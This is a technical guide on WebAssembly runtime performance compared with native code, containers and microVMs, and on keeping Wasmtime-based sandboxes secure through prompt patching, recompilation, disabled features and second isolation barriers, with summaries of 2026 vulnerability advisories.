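The benchmark is a demanding test for WebAssembly because Denis compiled the native version for the exact processor in the test machine, while many downloaded programs use only the features common to a wide range of processors. Each test ran only three iterations, so results from the shortest tests are noisy, and all the runtimes have had newer releases since. Even so, the results are a much better guide than *Not So Fast*, a 2019 paper by Jangda and colleagues that is now mainly of historical interest, though recent papers still cite it.

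### Why other programs may behave differently

Libsodium spends most of its time on arithmetic. Wide arithmetic would probably make little difference to a document converter, which spends much more of its time reading text, allocating memory and calling the host.

Bytecode Alliance's *wasmtime v39 to v45 ugprade benchmarks* shows that upgrading Wasmtime made some test programs faster and others slower. A test of the Keccak hash function needed 42% fewer processor cycles on v45 than on v39, and one of libsodium's encryption tests needed 31% fewer. A prime-number sieve needed 15% more, and a regular-expression test written in Go needed 12% more.

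Programs that contain an interpreter can slow down more. wingolog's *the value of a performance oracle* reports tests from April 2026 of a small bytecode interpreter written in Rust. On Wasmtime, the ordinary version of the interpreter took 4.3 times as long as a native version handwritten in assembly. Compiled to native code, the same Rust program took about 1.5 times as long as the assembly version, so running it as WebAssembly made it take about 2.9 times as long. A second design was faster than the first in native code but slower on Wasmtime, where it took 6.5 times as long as the assembly version.

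Wastrel, a tool that translates WebAssembly through the GCC compiler, reduced these figures to 2.4 and 2.3. Much of the slowdown therefore comes from the compiler rather than the WebAssembly format. A Python script in a sandbox also runs through an interpreter, so its developer should measure the script itself rather than rely on results for compiled C.

Languages with automatic memory management vary even more. Serrano and Findler (2025), in *A Snapshot of the Performance of Wasm Backends for Managed Languages*, compared WebAssembly versions of six language systems with their native versions:

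| System | Average time compared with native | Tests that ran correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Bigloo (Scheme) | 1.43 | 21 of 21 |
| Dart | 1.90 | 12 of 12 |
| OCaml, against its optimising native compiler | 2.12 | 7 of 7 |
| Hoot (Scheme) | 2.42 | 16 of 21 |
| Ruby | 6.31 | 7 of 10 |
| Haskell | 8.18 | 20 of 20 |

Haskell's version included Haskell's own garbage collector, compiled from C, instead of using WebAssembly's. Serrano and Findler blame the slowdown partly on the lack of newer WebAssembly features. Bigloo used those features and did much better.

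The tests ran in Node.js because, at the time, only browser engines supported everything these languages needed. They are weak evidence of how programs would perform with Wasmtime's newer, slower garbage collector. Browser engines have improved since. According to V8's *Speculative Optimizations for WebAssembly using Deopts and Inlining*, two changes to Chrome's engine made a set of small Dart tests more than 50% faster on average, but larger programs gained only 1% to 8%.

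### Translating WebAssembly to C

A developer can also translate a module into C and compile it with an ordinary C compiler. Denis tested this in July, in *The best WebAssembly runtime may still be no runtime at all*, using the translator wasm2c with added support for wide arithmetic. On the libsodium tests, the compiled code took 11% less time than Wasmer and 19% less than Wasmtime, and roughly 1.2 times as long as native code. The translated code can still use guard pages to confine memory accesses.

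This would suit developers who want to confine a library their application uses, such as the XZ compression library, because they know the code in advance and can compile it with the rest of the program. It's a poor choice for plugins that users install later, because the host would have to run a C compiler for each one and would lose fuel, epochs and the Component Model.

The translated program also needed less memory, because it had no runtime to load. Denis measured each process's peak memory and subtracted that of an empty module run the same way, which left only a couple of MiB for the module itself. Most of the difference was therefore a fixed amount of memory used by the runtime, which a host with 50 plugins has to load only once.

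### Start-up compared with containers and microVMs

Bauer and colleagues built Kirin, an experimental system that runs web services in Wasmtime, and compared it with Docker on an older Intel server. A new service was ready after 85 milliseconds on average in Kirin and 339 milliseconds in Docker. Kirin also handled about three times as many requests per second for a service that returned a short greeting, even though it created a new instance for every request. But a service that multiplied matrices took 3.55 times as long to answer in Kirin as in Docker, and one that simulated the motion of planets or other bodies took 1.67 times as long.

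Fiasco, Besozzi and colleagues (2025), in *WebAssembly and Unikernels*, compared Wasmtime with Firecracker, which runs each function in a small virtual machine called a microVM. They also measured microVMs that already had their network and other parts set up. All times are in milliseconds:

| Function | Wasmtime: start, then run | Firecracker: start, then run | Start of a prepared microVM |
|---|---|---|---|
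| Return the input | 5.6, run time not reported | 94.1, run time not reported | 30.1 |
| Draw a Mandelbrot set | 16.9, then 161.8 | 94.2, then 151.1 | 30.3 |
| Apply filters to an image | 188.0, then 149.1 | 96.3, then 101.2 | 31.1 |

Wasmtime's start-up time included compilation, whereas the microVM images already contained machine code. This explains the poor result for the image function, which includes a large image library. Compiling the function in advance would probably have removed most of the 188 milliseconds, but it would not have made the filters run faster.

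WasmEdge showed a smaller advantage in a test on Raspberry Pi computers. *Lumos* (Marcelino, Krennmair and colleagues, 2025) reports that modules compiled in advance reduced the time for a first request by at most 16% compared with containers. These requests passed through a full serverless platform, which adds its own delays. Once the functions were running, the compiled modules took up to 1.1 times as long as containers, and interpreted ones up to 55 times as long. Fetching and converting data took up to twice as long with compiled modules as with containers. The compiled modules also used 5 to 16 MB of memory, compared with under 1 MB for containers, but their files were 2.5 to 3.9 MB, compared with more than 80 MB for containers.

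A runtime that starts quickly can still handle fewer requests on a busy server. In *Unlocking True Elasticity for the Cloud-Native Era with Dandelion* (2025), a server multiplying small matrices reached its limit at 2,600 requests per second with Wasmtime and 3,000 with Firecracker. Wasmtime created sandboxes quickly, but its compiled code was less efficient. Firecracker also benefited because 97% of its requests went to microVMs that were already running.

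Agents that run arbitrary code often need a sandbox with packages already installed. *Readie* (2026) found that sandboxes restored from snapshots, which are saved copies of a prepared environment, were ready in 0.29 to 0.42 seconds with the required packages loaded. But agents often need different packages in each session, so an old snapshot may not suit the next task. A small WebAssembly tool that carries its own libraries avoids this problem.

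### The break-even point

WebAssembly often starts sooner but runs more slowly, so a container will overtake it if the task is long enough. Let *t* be the native running time and *k* the slowdown in WebAssembly. The extra running time is *kt* − *t*, or (*k* − 1)*t*. The two options take equally long when this equals the start-up saving:

*t* = start-up saving / (*k* − 1)

For example, suppose WebAssembly starts 200 milliseconds sooner than a container and runs at 2.41 times native time. The break-even point is 200 / 1.41, or about 142 milliseconds of native running time. WebAssembly finishes first on shorter tasks and the container on longer ones. The same formula gives very different results for the measurements above:

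| Comparison | Start-up saving | Slowdown | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 200 ms | 2.41 | 142 ms |
| The same saving with wide arithmetic | 200 ms | 1.46 | 435 ms |
| Kirin and Docker, matrices | 254 ms | 3.55 | About 100 ms |
| Kirin and Docker, moving bodies | 254 ms | 1.67 | About 380 ms |
| Wasmtime and Firecracker, Mandelbrot set | 77 ms | 1.07 | About 1.1 s |

For the image function, whether WebAssembly or Firecracker finishes first depends on whether the microVM is new or prepared. The function's filters take 101 milliseconds to run in Firecracker. If a precompiled WebAssembly module could start in 5 milliseconds, it would start about 91 milliseconds sooner than a new microVM and finish first on work that takes Firecracker less than about 190 milliseconds, which includes the filters. It would start only 26 milliseconds sooner than a prepared microVM and finish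 first only on work that takes Firecracker less than about 55 milliseconds, so Firecracker would finish the filters first.

The start-up saving comes once per start, while the slowdown affects every call. In *AgentBound* (2025), containers added 150 to 400 milliseconds to the start of an MCP server and less than a millisecond to later operations. These servers usually run for a whole session. If a session has 100 calls of 5 milliseconds each, native running time totals 500 milliseconds, well past the break-even point in the first example. The container would save about half a second over the session, or 5 milliseconds per call, which no user would notice.

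Speed is often a minor concern for agent tools. Liu and colleagues broke down ToolPro's running time and found that most of the preparation time went to the model writing the program. The time in the sandbox was a small part of the total. Speed matters more for a heavy image converter or a server with thousands of users, because the slowdown increases the number of machines needed.

### Benchmarking a particular tool

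A developer can time the main stages separately with Wasmtime's library. This example uses a `linker` that already contains the tool's host functions:

```rust
let start = Instant::now();
let module = Module::from_file(&engine, "tool.wasm")?;
println!("compile: {:?}", start.elapsed());

let ready = linker.instantiate_pre(&module)?;
for _ in 0..1000 {
    let start = Instant::now();
    let mut store = Store::new(&engine, ());
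    let tool = ready.instantiate(&mut store)?;
    let created = start.elapsed();

    let run = tool.get_typed_func::<(), ()>(&mut store, "run")?;
    let start = Instant::now();
    run.call(&mut store, ())?;
    println!("create: {created:?}, run: {:?}", start.elapsed());
}
```

The test should use the same settings as the finished product, including epochs or fuel, which slow the guest down. It should also use real inputs of several sizes, since a tool that is faster than its native version on a one-page document may be slower on a 500-page one. The native version should be an optimised build of the same source code. It should run in the container or microVM the developer would otherwise choose, because a bare native process starts quickly but provides no sandbox.

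The first run is best reported separately because later runs benefit from cached files and prepared memory. For the later runs, the median shows the typical time, and the slowest 5% show whether some users wait much longer. A server also needs a test with many simultaneous calls. To measure memory, the developer can follow Denis's method and subtract the result for an empty module, then repeat the test with as many instances as the server will hold.

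If the tool is too slow, a profiler can show where the time goes. In a discussion started by Goodman (2024), Crichton recommended the Linux profiler `perf`, which shows host and guest code together. Running the same module on another runtime can also help, because a large difference in speed may mean the problem is in one of the runtimes and not in the tool. *Debugging Performance Issues in WebAssembly Runtimes via Mutation-based Inference* (2026) examined 12 performance problems in Wasmtime, Wasmer and WasmEdge, using a second runtime for comparison to find the instructions that ran unusually slowly.

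The developer should repeat the measurements after every runtime update. EthanBlackburn (2025), in *20% increase in component latency*, reported that components took about 20% longer to respond after an update from Wasmtime 34.0.2 to 35.0.0. Processor use looked slightly lower because the extra time was spent waiting, so a test that recorded only processor time would have made the update look like an improvement.

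## Handling flaws in the runtime: updates and a second barrier

Every protection described so far depends on the runtime's own code, and in 2026 that code needed frequent repairs. Wasmtime issues patch releases only for security problems and critical errors. Its long-term version 36 was at 36.0.3 in November 2025, 36.0.7 in April 2026 and 36.0.24 by 4 December, an increase of four patches in five months and then 17 in eight. Anyone who ships a sandbox therefore needs a routine for updates. A second barrier around the runtime helps when attackers may know of a flaw and the host hasn't yet installed the fix.

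### The April search

For three weeks before the April release, engineers from Mozilla, Akamai, F5 and the University of California San Diego used language-model agents to search Wasmtime for flaws. According to the Bytecode Alliance, the agents focused on the compilers and on the parts of the runtime written in "unsafe" Rust, where Rust's usual checks against memory errors don't apply. When an agent reported a possible flaw, the system tried to reproduce it with a working test, which filtered out false alarms.

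The 11 flaws they found were spread across the runtime:

| Part of Wasmtime | Flaws | Highest rating out of 10 | Possible effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winch, the baseline compiler | 4 | 9.0 | Access to host memory, leaked data, host crash |
| Cranelift, the default compiler | 2 | 9.0 | Access to host memory, host crash |
| Conversion of text between components | 3 | 6.9 | Reads or writes outside a buffer, host crash |
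| Other parts | 2 | 5.6 | Host crash, data leaked between instances |

The twelfth advisory concerned a minor flaw in version 43.0.0 that a user had come across in ordinary use.

Both critical flaws allowed a sandbox escape, but neither affected Cranelift on x86-64 processors, the combination that most production systems have used. The Winch flaw affected ARM64 processors and dated back to version 25.0.0, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-34987* (2026). It exposed a host only if the developer had chosen Winch. The Cranelift flaw also affected only ARM64, and Wasmtime's Spectre mitigations blocked it, according to JuliaLang's copy of the advisory. Those mitigations are on by default, so a host with default settings was safe from both escapes. The 9.0 ratings reflect the damage on a host that meets the conditions, and a developer has to read the advisory to find out whether theirs does.

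### What verification and fuzzing missed

The critical Cranelift flaw was in a part of the compiler that researchers had formally verified. Cranelift turns a module into an intermediate form, then uses "lowering rules" to replace each operation with machine instructions. The researchers built a mathematical model of these rules and checked that the instructions compute the same result as the operation they replace. Unlike a test, such a proof covers every possible input.

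Version 32.0.0 changed some of the rules, but nobody updated the model, so the proof still applied to the old rules. That change introduced the flaw, which stayed in Wasmtime for about a year. When the team updated the model, the verification flagged the flaw the agents had found. The method was sound, but it ran separately from everyday development. In April, the developers said they would speed up work to move the verification into Wasmtime's repository, where it would automatically check every change to the rules.

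**Fuzzing** takes less work. It runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and checks for crashes or wrong answers. One of two gaps in Wasmtime's fuzzers involved strings passed between components, which the runtime has to convert when the components use different text encodings. A fuzzer checked that valid strings arrived correctly, but none tested invalid strings, which a hostile component can send. The developers acknowledge that a fuzzer that tested them could conceivably have found all three string flaws.

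The other gap was the lack of continuous fuzzing on ARM64. Wasmtime relies on Google's OSS-Fuzz service for continuous fuzzing, and OSS-Fuzz has no ARM64 machines, so developers ran the fuzzers by hand when they changed ARM64 code. They don't know whether continuous fuzzing would have caught the April flaws. Wasmtime requires continuous fuzzing for every processor architecture in tier 1, its highest level of support, and an older list placed ARM64 in tier 2 because it lacked this.

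The Bytecode Alliance promised several other changes:

- New features will have to pass a search by language models before they can enter tier 1.
- The team will look for a way to run such searches continuously, and for a provider of ARM64 machines for fuzzing.
- Fuzzers will test whether invalid programs trap as they should. The developers have found this much harder than checking that valid programs give the right answer.

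### The October and December flaws

Cranelift needed three more critical fixes in the autumn:

| Advisory | Class of fault | Processors | Rating | First fixed versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-115889, October | Numeric truncation | All | 9.9 | 36.0.19, 43.0.0 |
| CVE-2026-115893, October | Wrong branch target | ARM64 | 9.9 | 36.0.19, 48.0.7, 49.0.4, 50.0.0 |
| RUSTSEC-2026-0637, December | Overflow in jump offsets | Not stated | 9.8 | 36.0.24, 48.0.11, 50.0.4, 51.0.1 |

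A numeric truncation occurs when a number is too big for the space reserved for it and loses its leading digits. This could make Cranelift use one value in a function in place of another and produce wrong machine code, as OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115889* (2026) explains. The second flaw could send a guest's code to an unintended location, according to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115893* (2026). Either flaw could let a guest escape the sandbox. Formal verification of the lowering rules would probably not have caught them, since neither seems to lie in the meaning of a single rule.

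To exploit either October flaw, an attacker must get a vulnerable copy of Wasmtime to compile a module the attacker controls. *Two Critical Wasmtime Flaws Could Let Malicious WebAssembly Modules Escape Sandboxes* (The Hacker News, 2026), a security news article, therefore rates the risk highest for services that compile other people's modules, and gives Fastly's cloud platform, which runs customers' code this way, as an example. The maintainers had reported no attacks. The October fixes were much less urgent for a desktop program that runs only its developer's own plugins.

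Neither the long-term version 36 nor the newest versions are safer in general. The truncation flaw affected version 36 but was already absent from version 43.0.0, which was out by early April. Users of the newest versions had therefore been safe from it for at least six months when the advisory appeared. The minor flaw in April, by contrast, affected only 43.0.0.

OffSeq listed the December flaw on 4 December with a score of 9.8, which assumes that an attacker needs no privileges. That looks too pessimistic, since an attacker presumably has to get a module compiled first, but a host that accepts modules from strangers should still treat the flaw as an emergency. On the same day, OffSeq listed a minor flaw that let a guest get around the limit on host-call fuel.

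### What a count of advisories measures

Wasmtime published four advisories in 2025 and twelve on a single day in April 2026. Crichton (2025) rated the most serious flaw "low" in *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2025-11-11*, and did the same in the notices for 7 and 24 October. But the Winch and Cranelift flaws from April were both present throughout that autumn. The number of advisories rose because people had started to look harder, not because the code had become more dangerous.

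A search that finds nothing new proves little about whether flaws remain. The agents found most of the flaws they reported in the first week and nothing new in the third. But the ARM64 flaw from October and the jump-offset flaw from December affected versions that were current in April, so both were in the code while the agents searched it.

Which flaws a project publishes also depends on how it defines a vulnerability. At least three of the 11 flaws from April could do no more than crash the host. Under Wasmtime's policy, these are vulnerabilities, but a project with a narrower policy might fix them as ordinary bugs and never publish an advisory.

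WasmEdge has a much shorter record. CVELogic's *linuxfoundation wasmedge CVE Vulnerabilities (1)* lists one vulnerability, an integer overflow in the check that keeps a guest inside its memory. A multiplication could wrap around to a small number, so the check allowed an access it should have refused, and the process crashed. Version 0.16.0-alpha.3 fixed it. *CVE-2025-69261* (2025), an entry from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates it 7.5 (high) on version 3 of the usual severity scale but 5.5 (medium) on version 4, so scores are only roughly comparable.

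WasmEdge is written in C++, so its single entry more likely means that few people have looked for flaws than that few exist. WasmEdge also compiles with LLVM, and a fault in LLVM could break WasmEdge's sandbox without being listed under WasmEdge's name.

Wasmer's clearest escape on record is still the one from 2023 that exposed the host's files. Intruder lists it with a score of 8.6 and says version 4.2.4 fixed it. Wasmer can also compile with Cranelift, so its users have reason to check which of Cranelift's 2026 fixes their version contains.

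Advisory counts are therefore poor evidence for choosing between the three runtimes. Better evidence is who searches the code for flaws, what the developers count as a vulnerability, and how long they keep repairing old versions. Wasmtime has the best public record on all three points, but in exchange its users have to install a patch about every two weeks.

### How much warning to expect

Wasmtime's developers have usually announced security releases in advance, without details. The three notices from autumn 2025 came two to seven days before the release. *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-04-09* (Crichton, 2026) gave three days' notice and said only that the worst flaw was critical.

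In May, Schneidereit (2026) asked the other maintainers in *Should we rethink our disclosure policy?* whether such notices still helped users. Crichton was tempted to drop them, because anyone who saw one could use a language model to find the flaw in the code before the fix came out. Chris Fallin replied that the notices mainly prompted companies to ask for the patches early, and that nobody running an important service should depend on the public release alone. The maintainers favoured a private list of organisations that had a plausible production use and renewed their membership regularly, but they had not settled the matter by the end of the discussion.

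A company that runs strangers' modules should ask to join any such arrangement. Everyone else can follow the Bytecode Alliance's security announcement list and assume that the warning and the fix will arrive together. The fix may even be late, because Wasmtime can publish releases only through GitHub's build service, and an outage there can delay a security release, according to the Wasmtime project.

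### Finding every copy

Updating the `wasmtime` command on a server doesn't update the copies of Wasmtime inside other programs. OSV's *CGA-46c7-pgpr-vm75* (2026) records one inside the command-line tool of wasmCloud, a platform for running components. A user of that tool may not know that it contains Wasmtime at all. These commands find copies in a developer's own projects:

```
cargo tree -i wasmtime
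cargo audit
pip show wasmtime
```

The first shows which parts of a Rust program use Wasmtime, and in which version. The second, which has to be installed separately, checks a Rust program's dependencies against the RustSec database, which lists the fixed versions for flaws such as *Miscompiled guest heap access enables sandbox escape on aarch64 Cranelift*. The third gives the version of Wasmtime's Python library. Libraries for languages other than Rust come out after the main release, so a fix may reach a Python host a little later.

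Runtimes installed from an operating system's packages need a separate check. Debian's *CVE-2026-54786* lists Wasmtime 26.0.1 in Debian's stable release as vulnerable to a flaw already fixed in the newer branches. Debian's *TEMP-0000000-DA2DA0* covers another advisory and lists every branch as vulnerable. The Wasmtime project stopped supporting version 26 long ago, so someone at Debian would have to adapt each fix by hand.

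Automation helps with routine cases. A bot proposed the April fix for the code editor Zed in a change dated the day after the release (git.secluded.site, *Update Rust crate wasmtime to v36.0.7*, 2026). A person still has to judge how urgent each flaw is. When the software company Tuleap updated Wasmtime in May to fix a possible host crash, its developer noted that the impact was limited because the code in question could also crash for other reasons.

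### Choosing a release line

Wasmtime guarantees security fixes for at most four release lines at a time: two long-term ones, whose numbers are multiples of 12, and the two latest ordinary ones. In early December 2026 these were:

| Version in use | Safe version | Support ends |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 36.0.24 | August 2027 |
| 48 | 48.0.11 | August 2028 |
| 50 | 50.0.4 | About 20 December 2026 |
| 51 | 51.0.1 | About 20 January 2027 |
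| Any other | None, so move to 48.0.11 or 51.0.1 | Already over |

Ordinary release lines expire quickly. In October, updating to 49.0.4 fixed both critical flaws. By December, version 49 was out of support, and its users had to move to version 50 to get the next fix. Long-term versions expire too, after two years. Version 24 received the April fixes but not the October ones, because its support had ended on 20 August.

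A long-term version suits most plugin hosts. Patch releases don't change the library's interface, so installing one should take minutes, whereas a new major version may require changes to the host's code. Support for the two long-term versions overlaps by a year, so a team on version 36 has until August 2027 to move to 48. An ordinary version suits only a host that needs a recent feature and has someone to update the runtime every month.

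Wasmtime issues no security advisories for release candidates, the test versions that appear about two weeks before each release, so these versions should never run untrusted code in production.

### Switching off what the tools don't need

Several of the 2026 flaws depended on an optional feature. Turning off 64-bit memories blocked the April escape in Cranelift. It also prevented a crash that Julia's *wasmtime has a panic when allocating a table* describes, the same one that Tuleap fixed in May. A host whose tools use none of the following features can disable them when it creates the engine:

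```rust
let mut config = Config::new();
config.strategy(Strategy::Cranelift);
config.wasm_memory64(false);
config.wasm_threads(false);
config.wasm_gc(false);
config.wasm_exceptions(false);
let engine = Engine::new(&config)?;
```

A module that needs one of these features will then fail to load, which is easy to notice and reverse. The second line selects Cranelift explicitly, so a later change elsewhere in the program doesn't bring in Winch unnoticed.

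Some features slow Wasmtime slightly and exist only to limit the damage from a flaw. They include the Spectre mitigations and the inaccessible region before each memory. Wasmtime also clears an instance's memory after use where it can, so that a later instance can't read leftover data even if another bug exposes that memory. A developer tuning a host for speed should leave all of these on, because they can also help against other kinds of attack. In the case of the April flaw, the Spectre mitigations blocked an attack that had nothing to do with Spectre.

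### Patching and recompiling

A patch repairs the compiler but not the machine code it has already produced. If a host compiled a hostile module with a flawed version of Cranelift and saved the result, the saved file still contains the faulty code after the update.

By default Wasmtime prevents this mistake, because its version check on precompiled files includes the last number, so 36.0.24 refuses a file from 36.0.23.

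Two settings in Wasmtime's *ModuleVersionStrategy* can defeat this check. One lets a host replace the version number with a custom string, and the other accepts files from any version. If the developer chooses a custom string and forgets to change it, old files keep loading after every patch. When anb (2023) asked about reusing compiled files across versions, the maintainer Pat Hickey answered that it was possible but dangerous, because the file format may change unpredictably. The option exists for patches known not to affect compiled modules, whereas a compiler fix does affect them.

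A safe update therefore has a fixed order. If the flaw is critical, the host first stops accepting new modules. The developer then installs the patch, deletes the compiled files and recompiles every module from its original `.wasm` file, which the host must have kept. Next, every process that uses Wasmtime has to restart, because a running process keeps the old runtime and machine code in memory. Finally, the developer repeats the access and exhaustion tests, after which the host can accept modules again.

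### A separate process for the runtime

Even if a team installs patches quickly, the runtime will still have flaws that nobody has reported yet. A guest that escapes the sandbox gains the rights of the process it runs in, so the easiest second barrier is to give that process very few rights.

The main application starts a worker process that contains the runtime and nothing else of value. API keys, passwords and the host functions that use them stay in the main application. When a guest calls `get-ticket`, for example, the worker sends the ticket number to the main application through a pipe and receives the ticket back. The main application has to treat each message as untrusted, because an attacker who escapes the sandbox controls the worker and not just the guest.

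On Linux, the worker can also install a system-call filter (seccomp) before it loads any guest, and the kernel then refuses any call the filter forbids. The CSV tool's worker needs to read files, manage memory and write to a pipe, but it never needs to start a program or open a network connection, so the filter can block both. A filter can check the numbers a program passes to the kernel but not text such as a file's path, so it can block opening files altogether but not just in certain folders.

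Restricting folders takes a different kernel feature, namespaces, which give a process its own view of the file system and the network. The small tool Bubblewrap sets them up in a single command:

```
bwrap --unshare-all --die-with-parent --clearenv \
  --ro-bind /usr /usr --symlink usr/lib /lib --symlink usr/lib64 /lib64 \
  --proc /proc --dev /dev \
  --ro-bind /srv/reports /srv/reports \
  --ro-bind csv_total.wasm /csv_total.wasm \
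  /usr/bin/wasmtime run -C cache=n --dir /srv/reports::/data /csv_total.wasm
```

If the guest escaped from Wasmtime here, it would have access to the system's programs and the reports folder, but no home directory, environment variables or network. The kernel also makes the folder read-only, which Wasmtime's own command line cannot do. The command works on Linux systems that let ordinary users create namespaces, and the path to `wasmtime` may need changing.

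### Containers and microVMs

A container is built from the same parts as this command: namespaces, a system-call filter and resource limits. It also provides a convenient way to package and distribute everything. Like the worker process, it shares the host's kernel, so an attacker who escapes the runtime can attack the kernel through any system call the container allows, typically a few hundred.

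A microVM gives the guest its own kernel. A hypervisor such as KVM, which is part of Linux, uses the processor to separate the virtual machine's memory from the host's. A program such as Firecracker provides the virtual network card and disk. An attacker who takes over the kernel inside the microVM still has to break through the hypervisor or one of these devices.

Hyperlight, an open-source project started by Microsoft, makes the virtual machine even smaller. It leaves out the operating system, so the machine runs only one program, which can call a few host functions. One version runs Wasmtime inside the virtual machine. A guest that escaped from Wasmtime would still be in a machine with no files, no network card and no kernel with system calls to attack.

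Each barrier requires trust in different code:

| Barrier around the runtime | What must hold if the runtime fails | What the attacker has meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Worker process with a filter | The kernel code behind the allowed calls | The worker's folders and its pipe to the application |
| Container | Much more of the kernel, and the container's settings | Everything in the container, including its network |
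| MicroVM | The hypervisor, the virtual devices and the host's code that serves them | Everything in the virtual machine |
| Hyperlight | The hypervisor and the host functions | The host functions |

### Two Linux flaws that exposed the host's memory

In autumn 2026, researchers broke through the virtual machine barrier twice. Paulos Yibelo of the security firm pwn.ai found the first flaw, PwnEscape, in a security challenge run by Vercel, a cloud company that puts each customer's code in a Firecracker microVM. Specially made network packets from inside a microVM could return pieces of the host's memory, about 32 bytes at a time. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that Vercel confirmed the leak on its live service. On their own test machines, the researchers also crashed the host and took control of it.

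The flaw was in the host's Linux kernel, not in Firecracker. The kernel's networking code, which handles packets after they leave the microVM, lacked the check. The kernel's maintainers rated the flaw 9.3 and added the check in five places, although the developer who wrote the fix described it as only one layer of defence. Language models helped find this flaw too. GPT-5.6 Sol was the main reasoning engine, and people directed it and tested its findings.

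The second flaw was in KVM itself. According to The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026), Oren Yomtov of Terra Security used it to read about 127 GB of a DigitalOcean server's memory from a rented virtual machine. On a shared server, such memory can include other customers' data. A 2022 security fix had introduced the flaw, a use-after-free in which KVM kept using a page of memory after the kernel had released it.

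Only servers with AMD processors and nested virtualisation turned on were vulnerable. This feature lets a virtual machine run others inside it, and many cloud providers had left it off. Operators could update the kernel or turn the feature off, so disabling unused features was again a useful defence. Severity ratings ranged from Red Hat's preliminary 5.6, based on the assumption that an attacker could only crash the host, to the Linux kernel team's 8.8. The higher rating is easier to defend, because the researchers had read the host's memory and, on their own server, changed it.

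Both attacks began with full control of a virtual machine, which a WebAssembly guest doesn't have. Through WASI, the guest can open connections, but it can't build raw packets or start a virtual machine. It would first have to escape from the runtime and then take over the surrounding kernel. These extra steps are the main argument for running WebAssembly inside a microVM instead of using only one of the two. Hyperlight would have exposed even less to PwnEscape because its virtual machines have no network card, though on Linux it does depend on KVM.

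Virtual machines also share files with the host, and this file sharing can have flaws of its own. The Hacker News' *Critical Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious Guest Code Read and Modify macOS* (September 2026) reported flaws in Docker Sandboxes, fixed in version 0.42.0, that exposed host files outside the workspace the user had chosen. With any barrier, sharing only one project folder is safer than sharing a whole home directory.

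### How much a second barrier adds

Suppose a host runs for 10 days a year with a known escape in its runtime, and for another 10 days with a known escape in its kernel. If these periods fall at random, both barriers are open together for about

10 × 10 / 365 ≈ 0.27 days a year

or between six and seven hours. Either barrier alone would be open for 10 days.

In practice the periods don't fall at random. The report on PwnEscape appeared on 15 October, and the fixes for Wasmtime's two critical flaws followed on 19 and 20 October. A team that put off all updates until November would have had unpatched flaws in both barriers at once. The calculation also leaves out flaws that only an attacker knows about. A second barrier helps most when the team updates it as promptly as the first.

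### Monty and other language-level sandboxes

A sandbox can also be just an interpreter. Pydantic's small Python interpreter, Monty, normally runs without WebAssembly. Pydantic's *Security Model* explains that the interpreter has no operation for opening a socket or starting a process. When a script tries to read a file, the interpreter pauses and passes the request to the host, which determines the response. By default, a script gets only a clock and some random data from outside.

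Monty never produces machine code from the script, so it can't have compiler flaws like Cranelift's. It also avoids much of the risk in other interpreters, because scripts can't load C libraries. But it runs only part of one language, while WebAssembly can confine an existing library written in C or Rust.

Pydantic's Monty interpreter could still contain a memory error, so its Python library runs each session in a worker process that starts with no environment variables, and the host treats every message from the worker as untrusted. By default, one worker serves up to 1,000 sessions, so an attacker who took it over could see the scripts and data of later users. Pydantic advises a limit of one session per worker when users don't trust each other. Monty adds no system-call filter or container, so the attacker could also open any file that the account running the worker can open. Someone who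 runs Monty on a server can restrict that access with the same kind of Bubblewrap command or container that suits Wasmtime.

vm2, which runs untrusted JavaScript inside Node.js, has a different design. The powerful functions already exist in Node.js, and the sandbox has to keep scripts away from them. In May 2026, OSV's *CVE-2026-26956* (2026) described a flaw, rated 9.8, that let scripts on Node.js 25 reach the host's process object and run commands. Version 3.10.5 of vm2 fixed it. A single overlooked path to a powerful function is enough to defeat this kind of sandbox, whereas Monty's developers would have to add a dangerous operation before a script could misuse it.

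### Choosing the barrier

The choice depends mostly on who wrote the guest and what else is on the machine. For a developer's own tools on a laptop, a worker process without keys is usually enough, because an attacker would have to take over a trusted tool through a malicious file and then escape the runtime. Plugins from a public registry should run in a container or under the Bubblewrap command, with no network access unless they need it.

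A service that compiles strangers' modules alongside other customers' data should put each customer in a separate microVM. A microVM takes about a tenth of a second to start, so the service can keep one running for each active customer and create a fresh WebAssembly instance inside it for every call. If a customer's module escapes from the runtime, it can reach only that customer's data. The service also has to patch the kernel on its hosts as promptly as it patches Wasmtime, or pay a cloud provider to do so.
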